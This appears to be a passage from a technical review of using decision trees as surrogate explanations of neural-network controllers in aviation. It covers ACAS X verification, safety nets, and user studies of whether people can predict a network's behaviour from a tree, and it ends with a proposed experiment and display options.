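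*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did much the same for an ACAS Xu network in 2021. They fixed the speeds of both aircraft and divided the remaining three inputs into 304,000 boxes. They first checked each box with DeepPoly, a fast program that calculates outer limits on the network's scores. They then tried Reluplex and another solver on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided.

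In the worst case, these checks become much harder as the network grows, and Reluplex makes rounding errors, so its proofs are not strictly guaranteed. A box may also include impossible combinations of inputs, so engineers have to check whether a counterexample could occur in flight. The method also works for trees that use weighted sums, but not for soft trees, because every state in a soft tree partly belongs to every leaf.

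### Checking every state

If there are only a few inputs and each takes a limited set of values, engineers can compare the outputs in every state. Christensen and colleagues did this for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical ACAS X systems. They trained neural networks to imitate the systems' tables and compared the advisories in all 2.2 million horizontal and 36.5 million vertical states. On average, the networks matched the tables in 99.65 percent of the horizontal states and 97.77 percent of the vertical states.

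They stored each state where the network disagreed with the table, along with the table's advisory, in a smaller table called a safety net. In operation, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the state is missing. Together, the two therefore give the original table's advisory in every listed state. They occupy about 5 mebibytes for the horizontal system and 223 for the vertical one, compared with at least 4,096 for a full ACAS X table. Unlike the 2021 box method, which covered continuous regions, this guarantee covers only the listed states. Between them, the software rounds to the nearest one.

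Christensen and colleagues suspect that many horizontal errors occur where angles wrap around, because −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range. In their training trials, the horizontal networks did worse than the vertical ones, which have no angles, but in the final systems the horizontal networks have the lower average error. The safety net is a complete list of disagreements, so fitting a disagreement tree to it would show whether they are concentrated at the wrap-around.

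For a surrogate, the tree would be compared with the network, as the imitation was with the original table. By a rough calculation, the two safety nets contain 7,500 and 810,000 exceptions, too many for anyone to memorise, though software can store them. Comparing every state also becomes impossible with many inputs. Thirty inputs with ten values each, about the size of Brittain and Wei's problem, would make $10^{30}$ states.

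### Ranking disagreements by consequence

These searches can find far more disagreements than engineers could explain to an operator, so they need an order of priority. A simple measure is

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency} \times \text{chance that the wrong prediction causes harm} \times \text{severity}$$

Suppose a tree predicts a speed change one step late once every 10 flight hours, and one in 10,000 of these errors leads to a loss of separation. It also misses an acceleration in a close encounter once every 1,000 flight hours, and one in 20 of those errors leads to a loss of separation. Per 100,000 flight hours, the late predictions would cause an expected 1 loss of separation and the missed accelerations 5. The missed acceleration should take priority, although it is a hundred times rarer.

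Simulated outcomes can help with the estimates, but they must be interpreted carefully. The first neural network that Julian and colleagues tested differed from the table in 2 percent of situations, yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters it had 1.27 near collisions per 10,000, compared with the table's 1.55. It also gave fewer alerts and reversed its advice less often. Many of the differences were therefore harmless or even useful for flying, but they could still mislead a person. In one encounter, a network's alert came seven seconds before the table's and prevented a near collision, but a pilot who had learned the table would not have expected it.

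Lee and colleagues' likelihood measure can help rank dangerous cases. Three of the near collisions they describe, which occurred with ACAS X but not TCAS, had values of about $10^{-4}$, $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-19}$, so the first deserves attention long before the last. These values are not probabilities per flight hour, so the frequency in the formula has to come from traffic data. The chance of harm is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often operators believe the tree's wrong prediction and act on it.

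## Testing whether people can predict behaviour from a tree

A forward prediction test, in which people say what the controller will do next in a given state, can show how often operators believe a tree's wrong predictions. A full version goes like this:

1. Choose the test states and record the network's action in each one.
2. Ask participants for predictions before they see the tree, or give some of them no tree at all. Otherwise a good score may only reflect common sense about flying or driving.
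3. Show participants the tree and explain how to read it.
4. Present each state and ask for the next action. Record the answer, the time it took and the participant's confidence.
5. Mark the answers.

Whether researchers mark answers against the tree or the network determines what the test measures. If the tree gives "decelerate" and the network accelerates, a participant who reads the tree correctly will be marked right against the tree but wrong against the network.

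Suppose the test has 20 states, and the tree and network disagree in 4 of them. Someone who follows the tree correctly in every state scores 100 percent against the tree and 80 percent against the network. Someone who follows it in 16 states, but senses that it is wrong in the other 4 and gives the network's action, scores 80 percent against the tree and 100 percent against the network. Marking against the tree would rank the second person lower, even though they are much better at predicting the network.

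Comparing people's predictions with the tree's outputs tests whether they can read the tree. But an operator needs to anticipate the network, and the only way to test that is to compare the predictions with what the network does.

### Four descriptions of a simulated car

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, recruited 231 people online and asked them to predict a self-driving car on a simulated three-lane highway. The car followed a decision tree with seven questions on three levels and eight leaves. Each participant received one of four descriptions, all with the same content:

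- the tree, drawn as a diagram
- a paragraph of text that a template produced from the tree
- a modified text with simpler wording and indented lines
- a program made of if-else statements

Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. The policy was the same in both versions. They then watched four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, or keeping its speed and hitting the car ahead, and rated their confidence. Finally, they repeated the four tasks with a description to consult.

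The main measure combines correctness with confidence:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c^{\text{after}}_i\,\delta^{\text{after}}_i \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} c^{\text{before}}_i\,\delta^{\text{before}}_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is +1 for a correct answer to question $i$ and −1 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ is the confidence, from 0.2 ("not confident") to 1 ("extremely confident"). Suppose someone first gets two answers right and two wrong, all with confidence 0.6, so the "before" sum is 0. With the description, they get three right and one wrong, all with confidence 0.8, so the "after" sum and the score are both 1.6. A confident error lowers the score more than a hesitant one, which suits operators because someone who is unsure is more likely to check.

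After adjustment for how well people had done without a description, those with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four answers right than those with the modified text, and 1.1 more than those with the basic text. The combined score was 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the modified text, and 1.4 points higher with the program than with the modified text. The tree probably helped more than the text because its readers can ignore every branch that doesn't apply, while readers of the text have to search all of it.

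No group repeated the clips without a description, so some of the improvement between rounds may come from seeing the clips a second time. This doesn't affect the comparison between formats.

Participants still rated the modified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than the other three formats, and their trust in the system did not differ significantly between formats. Engineers who chose the format that people rated most useful would therefore have chosen one that led to worse predictions. Kravaris and colleagues did not test prediction in their evaluation with Spanish air traffic operators, so they could have missed a difference like this.

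Seeing the car crash in the first video worsened people's attitude to the system but had no significant effect on their scores. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a parallel study in which people who had first seen an AI fail made less accurate decisions, so whether seeing a failure affects performance is probably still an open question.

Experience with computer science also mattered. Among people with little of it, the modified text gained about 2.2 points on the combined score relative to the tree, and 1.4 relative to the program. The paper doesn't make clear whether the tree lost its advantage among these people or only had a smaller one. This omission matters because most pilots and air traffic controllers are probably more like the 185 participants who reported no computer science experience than the 46 who did.

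*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the same experiment, includes more of the participants' comments. One person wrote that the program made them doubt their first choice, and another called it "functionally useless". A participant who had the tree said it drew attention to the other car that mattered most. Tambwekar and colleagues confirm that the closest car was the biggest factor in the policy. If this participant's experience is typical, people may learn from a tree what to watch even if they don't trace every branch.

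The tree in this experiment was the car's actual policy, which limits what the results show about surrogate trees. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose this deliberately because distilled trees may only approximate the policy, which they regard as a critical flaw. They marked answers against what the car did, which is the right standard for an operator, but the tree's action always matched the car's. Participants who read the tree correctly therefore could not be misled by it.

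The policy was also unusually easy to explain. It was one of 200 that online workers had written for this highway, using a fixed list of conditions. A person writing a tree probably chooses conditions that people would consider when driving, whereas CART may choose conditions that make no sense to a driver. People might therefore predict behaviour less accurately from a distilled tree of the same size, even in states where the tree matches the network.

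### Deeper trees, slower answers and more trust

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing surrogates in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* (explainable AI). Their trees were meant as simplified descriptions of a separate model. The researchers, from Cardiff University and the aircraft maker Airbus, told 57 psychology students that an AI had learned to identify which region a wine came from and was now nearly perfect. They asked the students to do the task as well as the AI.

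The wines came from a public dataset with three categories and 13 measurements. After a pilot, the researchers made the task easier by keeping only two categories and seven measurements, such as alcohol, hue and magnesium, each on a scale from 0 to 100. This left 130 wines.

Three groups had trees of depth one, two and three respectively, and a control group had no tree. The published statistics imply about 15 students for each tree and 13 in the control group. Everyone classified 60 wines with feedback after each answer and then 60 without. The students with trees could see them throughout both rounds, and then did a further round with neither tree nor feedback.

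All three trees raised accuracy well above the control group's. The gains were similar, even between the tree with a single question and the tree with three levels of questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similarity to a ceiling effect, meaning that scores were already so high that a better tree could hardly raise them. They note the same problem in a research programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that included 11 user studies with about 12,700 participants. Many of the tasks were so easy that explanations did not improve performance. A forward prediction test for operators should therefore include states where people often predict wrongly without help.

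Depth had a much clearer effect on speed. Students with the depth-three tree took roughly three times as long per decision as those with the depth-one tree, and most of the increase came between depths two and three. This could be a serious problem in air traffic control. If a network gives each aircraft an instruction every 12 seconds, someone watching ten aircraft has little more than a second for each prediction. Nobody could work through a tree that often, so an air traffic controller would have to memorise it or use it for only some predictions.

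Trust and self-rated understanding also rose with depth, even though accuracy did not. Students given trees of depth one or two generally trusted the AI less than the control group did, so a very simple description may be worse for trust than none. Perhaps the deeper tree matched the AI more closely and deserved more trust, but the paper gives no fidelity figures to check this. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that people who have worked hard to read a tree may justify the effort by deciding that the system is trustworthy. If so, people could trust a system more after reading a long tree than a short one, even if the long tree was less accurate.

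Accuracy fell significantly when the students no longer had the tree. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that the tree had lasting benefits, but their evidence for this is weak. They report no statistical test comparing the students' final round with the control group's results. The control group also did only two rounds, so the students who used the tree had 60 more trials of practice. With only 130 wines for 180 trials, at least 50 of those students' trials repeated a wine they had already seen. The round without the tree is probably the most important part of the experiment for aviation, because a pilot who learns a tree in training has to use it from memory. Whether the benefits last needs a proper test, ideally after weeks instead of minutes.

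The paper is also unclear about what counted as a correct answer. It says the students predicted the AI's output, but the feedback appears to have been the wine's region in the dataset, and the paper mentions no separate record of the AI's answers. A nearly perfect AI would rarely disagree with the dataset, but if it misclassified 2 percent of the wines, a round of 60 would include about one of them, and a student who correctly predicted that mistake would lose a point. Marking against the truth is a third method, and it measures whether people can do the task themselves. Most control tasks can't be marked this way because they have no answer key.

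The students' task of classifying wines also differed greatly from an operator's work. They had nothing at stake and no other work to do, and one wine had no effect on the next, whereas an aircraft's next state depends on the network's last action.

### Tests marked against the tree

Two studies with the maze video game Ms. Pac-Man measured only whether people can read a tree. In October 2025, Qian and Zhao tested 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. In November 2026, Qian and colleagues reported a study of the same design with 50 people, as part of their work on ReShap. In both, participants answered four questions by working out which action a decision tree gave for some game states, and afterwards rated their trust in the tree. Accuracy was the share of answers that matched the tree's output, even though the tree was made from recordings of a neural network playing the game.

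The questions required no knowledge of the game. The tree's inputs are numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and nobody knows what they stand for. One question in the 2026 study gives these values:

- Feature 2: 6,187.522
- Feature 4: 765.015
- Feature 12: 6,892.513

To use the tree that Qian and Zhao describe, a reader first checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. If it is, the reader checks whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, and if so, whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. If all three conditions hold, the answer is action 7. Anyone who can compare two numbers can do this, so a correct answer doesn't show that they understand when Ms. Pac-Man turns or why.

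This question fits the 2025 tree but not the one in the 2026 paper. The 2026 tree tests feature 13 first, and none of the four questions gives a value for it. The later study may therefore have reused the earlier tree, and perhaps some of the earlier answers, so it is safer not to count the two studies as independent evidence.

Qian and colleagues chose to test a decision tree partly because it earned more reward than the network it imitated, but this is irrelevant to how well the tree describes the network. To measure trust, they asked how far people would rely on the tree's decisions, whereas an operator needs to know how far to rely on the tree as a guide to the network's decisions. The Cardiff questionnaire was better in this respect because it had separate questions about trust in the AI and trust in the tree's explanation of it.

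Marking people's answers against the tree rather than the network can greatly affect their scores. One of Qian and Zhao's trees, for the game Road Runner, matched its network in only 54.7 percent of states. They did not test people on this tree, but a person who read it perfectly would have scored 100 percent by their method, which marks answers against the tree, and only about 55 percent at predicting the network.

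Two older studies also focused on how well people understand the model they are shown. The graduate students in Bastani and colleagues' 2017 experiment found the extracted trees at least as easy to interpret as the alternatives. Silva, Gombolay and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees Applied to Reinforcement Learning*, compared a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network, and people found the network significantly harder to interpret. The network was an easy comparison to beat, since hardly anyone could work out its action by hand.

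### Combining reading accuracy with fidelity

These experiments give good reason to believe that people can follow a tree with two or three levels when it is in front of them. To estimate how well they would then predict a network, engineers might try combining this with the tree's fidelity. If a person gives the tree's action in a share $p$ of states, and the tree's fidelity is $F$, the expected accuracy at predicting the network is

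$$A = pF + (1-p)\,q\,(1-F)$$

where $q$ is the chance that someone who departs from the tree in the disagreement region happens to give the network's action. The first term covers states where the person follows the tree and the tree is right. The second covers states where the tree is wrong and the person's departure from it happens to be correct.

Guo and colleagues made ordinary depth-three trees for two aircraft-separation networks on the same route layout, one with a fidelity of 89 percent and the other 59 percent. Suppose people read both trees equally well, with $p$ at 95 percent, and that $q$ is one half because there are two other speed instructions. They would predict the first network correctly 85 percent of the time and the second only 57 percent. A test marked against the tree would give 95 percent in both cases.

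The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that people follow the tree equally often whether it is right or wrong. An experienced air traffic controller might depart from the tree mainly where it is wrong, and do better than the formula predicts. A novice under time pressure might misread the tree more often than a student with nothing else to do, and do worse. None of the experiments measured this, so multiplying their results by a fidelity score would not reliably show how well operators would predict a network.

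Researchers could learn more from the same participants by marking every answer twice, once against the tree and once against the network. This would take little extra work, since they can compute the network's action for any state they use. But they would have to choose the states deliberately, to include some where the tree and network disagree. If a tree has a fidelity of 90 percent and researchers pick four states at random, the tree and network have about a two-in-three chance ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$) of agreeing in all four, in which case both markings give the same result.

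## Whether operators mispredict where the surrogate is wrong

By definition, someone who always predicts the tree's action will be wrong about the network in every state where the two disagree. Researchers still need to measure how often people follow the tree in those states, and how often they would have predicted the network correctly there without it. If they would have been wrong anyway, the tree does no extra harm.

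### A better average with worse close encounters

In the earlier example of 10,000 test states, the tree matched the network in 98 percent of routine states and 58 percent of close encounters. Suppose operators who have never seen the tree correctly predict what the network will do in 80 percent of routine states and 70 percent of close encounters.

| States | Number | Right without a tree | Right by always following the tree |
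|---|---|---|---|
| Routine flight | 9,500 | 7,600 (80%) | 9,310 (98%) |
| Close encounters | 500 | 350 (70%) | 290 (58%) |
| All | 10,000 | 7,950 (79.5%) | 9,600 (96%) |

Following the tree adds 1,710 correct predictions in routine flight and loses 60 in close encounters. A study that reported only the average would show a 16.5-point improvement, even though operators predict less accurately in close encounters, where a wrong prediction is most dangerous.

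Strictly following the tree helps in any kind of situation where its fidelity is higher than operators' unaided accuracy. The 70 percent figure is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If operators without the tree could predict the network in only half of close encounters, the same tree would help them there too.

The loss of 60 is also a net figure. Strict followers are wrong in all 210 close encounters where the tree and network disagree. Unaided operators were right in 350 close encounters and the tree is right in 290, so unaided operators must have been right in at least 60 of the 210.

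Real people don't follow a tree every time. The previous section's formula, $A = pF + (1-p)\,q\,(1-F)$, allows for this. If people follow the tree 90 percent of the time in close encounters, and name the network's action in half of the cases where they depart from a wrong tree, their accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.58 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.42 \approx 0.54$$

This is worse than the 58 percent for strict followers. The formula assumes that people depart from the tree equally often whether it is right or wrong, so their departures lose 5.8 points where it is right and gain only 2.1 where it is wrong. Departing from the tree pays off only for someone who has some sense of where it fails. A more realistic formula has separate rates for the two kinds of state:

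$$A = F\,p_{\text{right}} + (1-F)\,(1-p_{\text{wrong}})\,q$$

Suppose an experienced air traffic controller follows the tree in 95 percent of the close encounters where it is right and 50 percent of those where it is wrong. Suppose also that when the controller departs from the tree where it is wrong, they name the network's action four times out of five. They would then predict the network's action correctly in 72 percent of close encounters, slightly better than without a tree. Whether the tree helps or harms in close encounters therefore depends largely on $p_{\text{wrong}}$, the share of disagreement states in which people follow the tree.

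### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have measured $p_{\text{wrong}}$ for a surrogate tree by scoring people against the network in states where the tree and network disagree. Tambwekar and Gombolay's tree never disagreed with the car, so their study had no such states. In November 2026, Qian and colleagues scored people only against their surrogate tree.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this, using a language model to put a surrogate tree's path into words. Their participants watched part of an agent's run and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with no explanation or with two other kinds of automatically generated explanation. However, this analysis pools all the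 predictions, so it could hide worse predictions in states where the tree was wrong, as the average does in the table above. Looking for mistakes may also have made participants more sceptical than a busy operator would be.

The most direct evidence that an explanation can lead people to a wrong prediction comes from a board game. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), 69 people, mostly students, predicted the moves of a program playing a game like tic-tac-toe on 36 squares. Thirty-five of them had an added display of the five moves that the program had rated highest on its previous turn. The list was accurate for that turn, but the opponent had moved since. Before the ninth move of the first game, the position had changed so much that the program's next choice, square F3, was not on the list. Only 8 of the 35 people with the display predicted F3, compared with 20 of the 34 without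 it.

The display probably explains only part of this gap. Ten people in the first group and five in the second chose a move from the list, and five extra people can't account for a difference of twelve correct predictions. The two versions differed in 13 ways, so another change or chance may have contributed. The display also helped with three other moves. Over all 17 predictions, the group with the display did slightly worse, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

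The same group gave significantly better descriptions of how the program worked. For instance, they were more likely to notice that it ignored its opponent's moves. So an operator who can explain a network well may still predict its behavior badly, and a questionnaire about understanding would not detect this.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) reports a real case in which explanations improved people's predictions on average but worsened them on some images. People looked at 89 photographs and predicted which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. A group of 41 had no explanation, and another 46 also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier. The maps raised the share of correct predictions by 8 points on average, but lowered it on 33 of the 89 images. Some of those 33 drops are probably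 noise, since each comparison involves fewer than 50 people per group. Still, the maps raised the average share of correct predictions by about 14 points on images the classifier got wrong and lowered it by about 3 points on images it got right.

A saliency map doesn't show a label, so nobody could copy a wrong answer from it as they could from a tree. But the study also tested people without explanations, who expected the classifier to be right in 73 percent of trials. Yang and colleagues argue that people assume an AI will decide as they would themselves. If operators do the same, they will predict a network well where it acts as a human colleague would and badly where it has learned different tactics. A tree that is wrong mainly where the tactics differ would spoil few correct predictions, because operators would have made few there without it.

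### Reading too much into a description

An ordinary tree gives an action for every state but doesn't show where that action is unreliable. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) report in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that people often overlook this kind of missing information. They showed 200 people explanations of models that estimated disease risk. Half saw a decision tree and half saw logistic regression. Each explanation matched its model perfectly, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

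For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it could not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". When the explanation was the model itself, such as a drawn tree, half of the participants correctly judged the statement that it could settle. Participants did much worse on statements that the explanations could not settle, where the best score for any type of explanation was 39 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing. People with the decision tree recognised these limits significantly less often than people with logistic regression. Those who read too much into the model's structure were more confident than those who realised that it could not settle the question.

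These mistakes were about things such as which input counted most, and the tree in the study was always right about the model's output. Xuan and colleagues did not test a different kind of over-reading, assuming that a surrogate is right in every state. That assumption seems at least as tempting, because the surrogate gives an answer for every state. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes a similar problem with the language model GPT-4, in which a factually correct explanation of one answer could lead people to mispredict the model's answers to related questions.

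Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built surrogates meant to mislead people. They made a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, and three sets of if-then rules that matched its outputs in 97 to 99 percent of cases. Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Description shown | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
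|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9% |
| Rules with race and gender | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules without race or gender | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules without race or gender, but with past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups are large, even though the students were warned that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. High fidelity therefore doesn't prevent a surrogate from misleading people about how a model works. The study is weaker evidence that people will mispredict the model's output, because a student who trusted the last set of rules could still have predicted it in about 98 percent of cases while being wrong about the model's reasons.

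A surrogate that was accurate in testing can mislead operators when conditions change. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity while using a different input from the model, as long as the two inputs always move together. Suppose engineers train an aircraft network in a simulator without wind, where an aircraft's speed through the air equals its speed over the ground. The network might respond to ground speed while the tree tests airspeed. They would agree in every test state, but in a strong headwind an operator using the tree could expect the wrong instruction.

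People may also come to treat a tree and the AI it describes as a single thing. In the Cardiff and Airbus wine experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between students' trust in the AI and their trust in the tree rose from 0.46 before training to 0.60 after training and 0.74 after the test with the tree. Someone who no longer separates the two might be slow to suspect that the AI is about to do something the tree doesn't predict. But the two kinds of trust may simply be correlated because some people give high ratings to everything, or because the tree described the AI well, which would give students good reason to trust both. Zhang and colleagues call for research on cases where fidelity is relatively poor.

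Ratings of trust may be a poor guide to what people do. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared faithful explanations with random ones for a classifier that was 97 percent accurate. People reported similar trust with both kinds, yet followed the classifier's recommendations more often when the explanations were faithful. This is mildly encouraging, since people evidently responded to the quality of the explanations. But a tree that is wrong in only a few states would be much harder to recognize as unfaithful than random explanations are.

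### Rules that include their own limits

If people go wrong because they can't tell where an explanation applies, then stating its limits should help. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, tested this with 26 students who had studied machine learning. An anchor is an if-then rule for part of a model's behaviour, such as "if a review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model will rate it positive". The method searches for a rule that covers as many cases as possible while matching the model's output in at least 95 percent of them, which is a fidelity of 95 percent or more. The rule makes no prediction about other cases.

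Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, an earlier method that explains a single output by giving a weight to each word or other input. The reader has to guess whether the same weights apply to the next case. The students predicted what several models would do on new cases, and could answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. These are the results for a model that answered questions about a picture:

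| Explanation | Questions predicted | Correct among those | Wrong predictions, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 61.5% | about 15% |
| LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | about 30% |
| Anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% | about 2% |

With LIME, the students attempted far more predictions but were no more accurate, so the share of questions with a confident error roughly doubled. They also made more correct predictions, so a count of correct answers would have favoured LIME. With an anchor, they mostly recognised when not to make a prediction.

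More explanation did not always help either. When the students predicted a model's forecasts about released prisoners, they were right 83.1 percent of the time with no explanation, 98.1 percent after one LIME explanation and 72.9 percent after two. Each LIME figure comes from only about 13 students who made ten predictions apiece, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a decision tree imitating a whole model can also lead people to wrong conclusions, because it is unclear when the tree is faithful, but they did not test such a tree. The comparison with LIME supports their argument, since a plain tree also doesn't state where it applies, and it gives an answer for every case. Anchors give no answer for most cases, and after seeing one anchor, the students made predictions for only 25 to 43 percent of cases, depending on the task. An operator would have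 to rely on judgement for the rest, but in the close encounters of the 10,000-state example, unaided judgement was better than the tree.

### Why operators may do better than students

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, working with systems they had never used. Pilots and air traffic controllers have their own expectations of what should happen in a close encounter, so they may reject a prediction that looks wrong. Expertise helps less when the network does something no human would do, because the operator may reject the tree's prediction and still not predict the network's action.

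Operators also see what the network does after each prediction and can learn the exceptions that recur, though how quickly depends on their job. In an earlier example, a tree predicted a speed change one step late once every 10 flight hours and missed an acceleration in a close encounter once every 1,000 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet the late prediction about 80 times a year and the missed acceleration less than once. An air traffic controller watching ten aircraft at a time would meet the missed acceleration about once every 100 working hours. So an individual pilot would learn very little about the dangerous exceptions from experience, while air traffic controllers might well learn them, provided they were predicting the network's actions and noticed when their predictions were wrong.

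Experience can also make people forget what they learned in training. Denis Javaux, studying how pilots learn conventional autopilots, argued in 2002 that pilots tend to forget the conditions an autopilot's behavior depends on when those conditions are nearly always met in everyday flying. A pilot who learned that a tree is wrong in certain encounters could similarly forget this after months in which the tree was right every time.

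Many disagreements are also harmless. In the 10,000-state example, 190 of the tree's 400 errors happen in routine flight, where operators usually have time to notice and adjust. A wrong prediction also does no damage unless someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. These are reasons to expect less harm from the average error, but they give little reassurance about close encounters, where operators have the least time.

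Relying on a tree would probably lead some operators to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. People applied the move list and the LIME weights where these no longer held, and operators could easily make the same mistake with a tree. The size of the effect among trained operators is unknown. It could be small enough for the tree's benefits to outweigh it, even in close encounters.

### An experiment to settle the question

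A fairly small experiment could measure the effect. It would compare operators with and without a tree, in states where the tree is right and states where it is wrong:

1. Recruit pilots or air traffic controllers and assign them at random to two groups. One group studies the tree. The other spends the same time watching recordings of the network, so that any difference doesn't come from extra training.
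2. Draw close encounters at random from flights that engineers did not use to build the tree, with no more than one state from each encounter. Give different people different states. Do the same for routine flight.
3. Show each state for as long as an operator would have in service. Ask what the network will do next and how confident the person is.
4. Give no feedback during the test, because people would otherwise start to learn the exceptions.
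5. Score every answer against the network. Also record whether it matches the tree.

Asking everyone for predictions both before and after the training would show how much each person's predictions changed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this two-phase design for language models. Both groups would have to make the predictions twice, since people may improve through practice alone.

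The test states need to be chosen with care. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes a test in which people predicted an agent's actions in states they had not been shown. The states were balanced so that each action came up equally often, and people could not score well by always giving the most common answer. This would be useful for a network that nearly always holds speed, although the results would then need reweighting to match real traffic. One of the paper's two tasks also left out states with several equally good actions, to avoid ambiguity. A test of a surrogate should keep such states, because a tree and a network may often disagree there.

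To find out how many predictions the experiment needs, suppose the true accuracy in close encounters is 70 percent without the tree and 58 percent with it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.58 \times 0.42\big]}{(0.70 - 0.58)^2} \approx 247$$

independent predictions, or about 250. Predictions by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person judges 20 close encounters and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the number rises by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, to about 716 predictions. That means 36 people in each group.

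With a fidelity of 58 percent, about 8 of each person's 20 close encounters would be disagreement states, which is enough to analyze separately. If unaided operators were right in 29 percent of those states, the lowest figure consistent with the example, the experiment could detect a fall to about 16 percent.

The share of people who give the tree's wrong action is not by itself a measure of the tree's influence, since some people would have chosen that action anyway. Researchers should subtract the share in the other group who choose it:

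$$\text{misled} = P(\text{tree's action} \mid \text{tree}) - P(\text{tree's action} \mid \text{no tree})$$

with both probabilities taken over disagreement states. If 80 percent of people with the tree give its wrong action and 45 percent of people without it do the same, the tree accounts for 35 points.

The confidence ratings would show how dangerous these errors are, because people are less likely to check a prediction they are sure of. If people with the tree were wrong more often and more confident in states where the tree and the network disagree, the tree would be riskier than its effect on accuracy alone suggests. A second session some months later, without the tree in view, would test whether operators who had been using the system had learned or forgotten the exceptions.

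## Presenting an imperfect surrogate to operators

Until someone runs such an experiment, engineers have to present trees without knowing how often operators will follow a tree where it is wrong. They can mark the less reliable parts of a tree in advance, have software compare the tree with the network during operation, or show a forecast of the network's next few actions. Each option takes up some of the operator's time, memory or screen space.

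### Marking the weak spots

The simplest way to show operators where a surrogate is unreliable is to report its fidelity separately for each kind of situation. In the 10,000-state example, a training manual would state that the tree matches the network in 98 of 100 routine states but only 58 of 100 close encounters. This takes one line per situation and replaces an average that can make the tree look better or worse than it is in a given situation. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, imitated a network that docks a simulated ship. Their tree's errors were usually largest early in a run, far from the harbour, so its average made it look worse than it was near the quay. They also ended each test run at step 800, because most ships had berthed by then and the repetitive states that followed would have inflated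 the score.

An operator shown a figure of 58 percent still has to decide whether to use the tree. In the example, operators predict 70 percent of close encounters correctly on their own, so they should ignore the tree in those encounters. Engineers can make that decision for them by adding a question such as "Is another aircraft close?" that leads to a leaf marked "no reliable prediction". People seem to respect such gaps, since the students who used anchors made few wrong predictions. But gaps leave operators without help in the situations where a prediction matters most, and engineers can decide where to put them only after measuring operators' unaided accuracy as well as the tree's fidelity.

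Listing exceptions can be better than leaving a blank, because each exception gives the network's actual action. Suppose three exception rules apply to 140 of the 500 close encounters. In 120 of these, the rule is right and the tree is wrong, and in the other 20 the reverse is true. The tree alone is right in 290 close encounters, so an operator who applies the rules first and then the tree is right in $290 + 120 - 20 = 390$.

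| What the operator uses | Right in routine flight | Right in close encounters | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree everywhere | 9,310 | 290 | 9,600 |
| Tree with close encounters left blank | 9,310 | 350 | 9,660 |
| Tree with three exceptions | 9,310 | 390 | 9,700 |

These totals assume that operators have time to apply the exceptions. A depth-three tree requires at most three comparisons, and three exceptions with three conditions each can add nine more. An air traffic controller with little more than a second per prediction would have to memorize the exceptions and might forget the rare ones.

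A long list can also miss most of the disagreements, as Rida and colleagues found with about 62 rules. An operator who has learned the list may assume the tree is right everywhere else, so the manual should state what share of the known disagreements the list covers. A reasonable compromise is to leave the low-fidelity situations blank and teach only the two or three exceptions with the highest risk.

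### Comparing tree and network during operation

Software can run the tree and the network side by side and flag every mismatch, so it doesn't need a list of exceptions. If the network accelerates an aircraft while the tree's path leads to "decelerate", the software can withhold the tree's explanation. Otherwise, the display might confuse operators by explaining an instruction that the network never gave.

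The check compares only actions, so it misses cases where the tree picks the right action for the wrong reason. It can also produce many flags. If ten aircraft each get five instructions a minute, a tree with 96 percent fidelity would trigger about two flags a minute. Flagging only close encounters would roughly halve that.

The flag also comes too late to help a pilot anticipate what the network will do, because the software compares the tree's action with the network's in the current state, when the network is already issuing its instruction. A pilot who expected the aircraft to slow down learns of the mistake as it speeds up. The flag can still warn the pilot not to rely on the tree for the next few predictions, and engineers can use the log of flags to find new exceptions.

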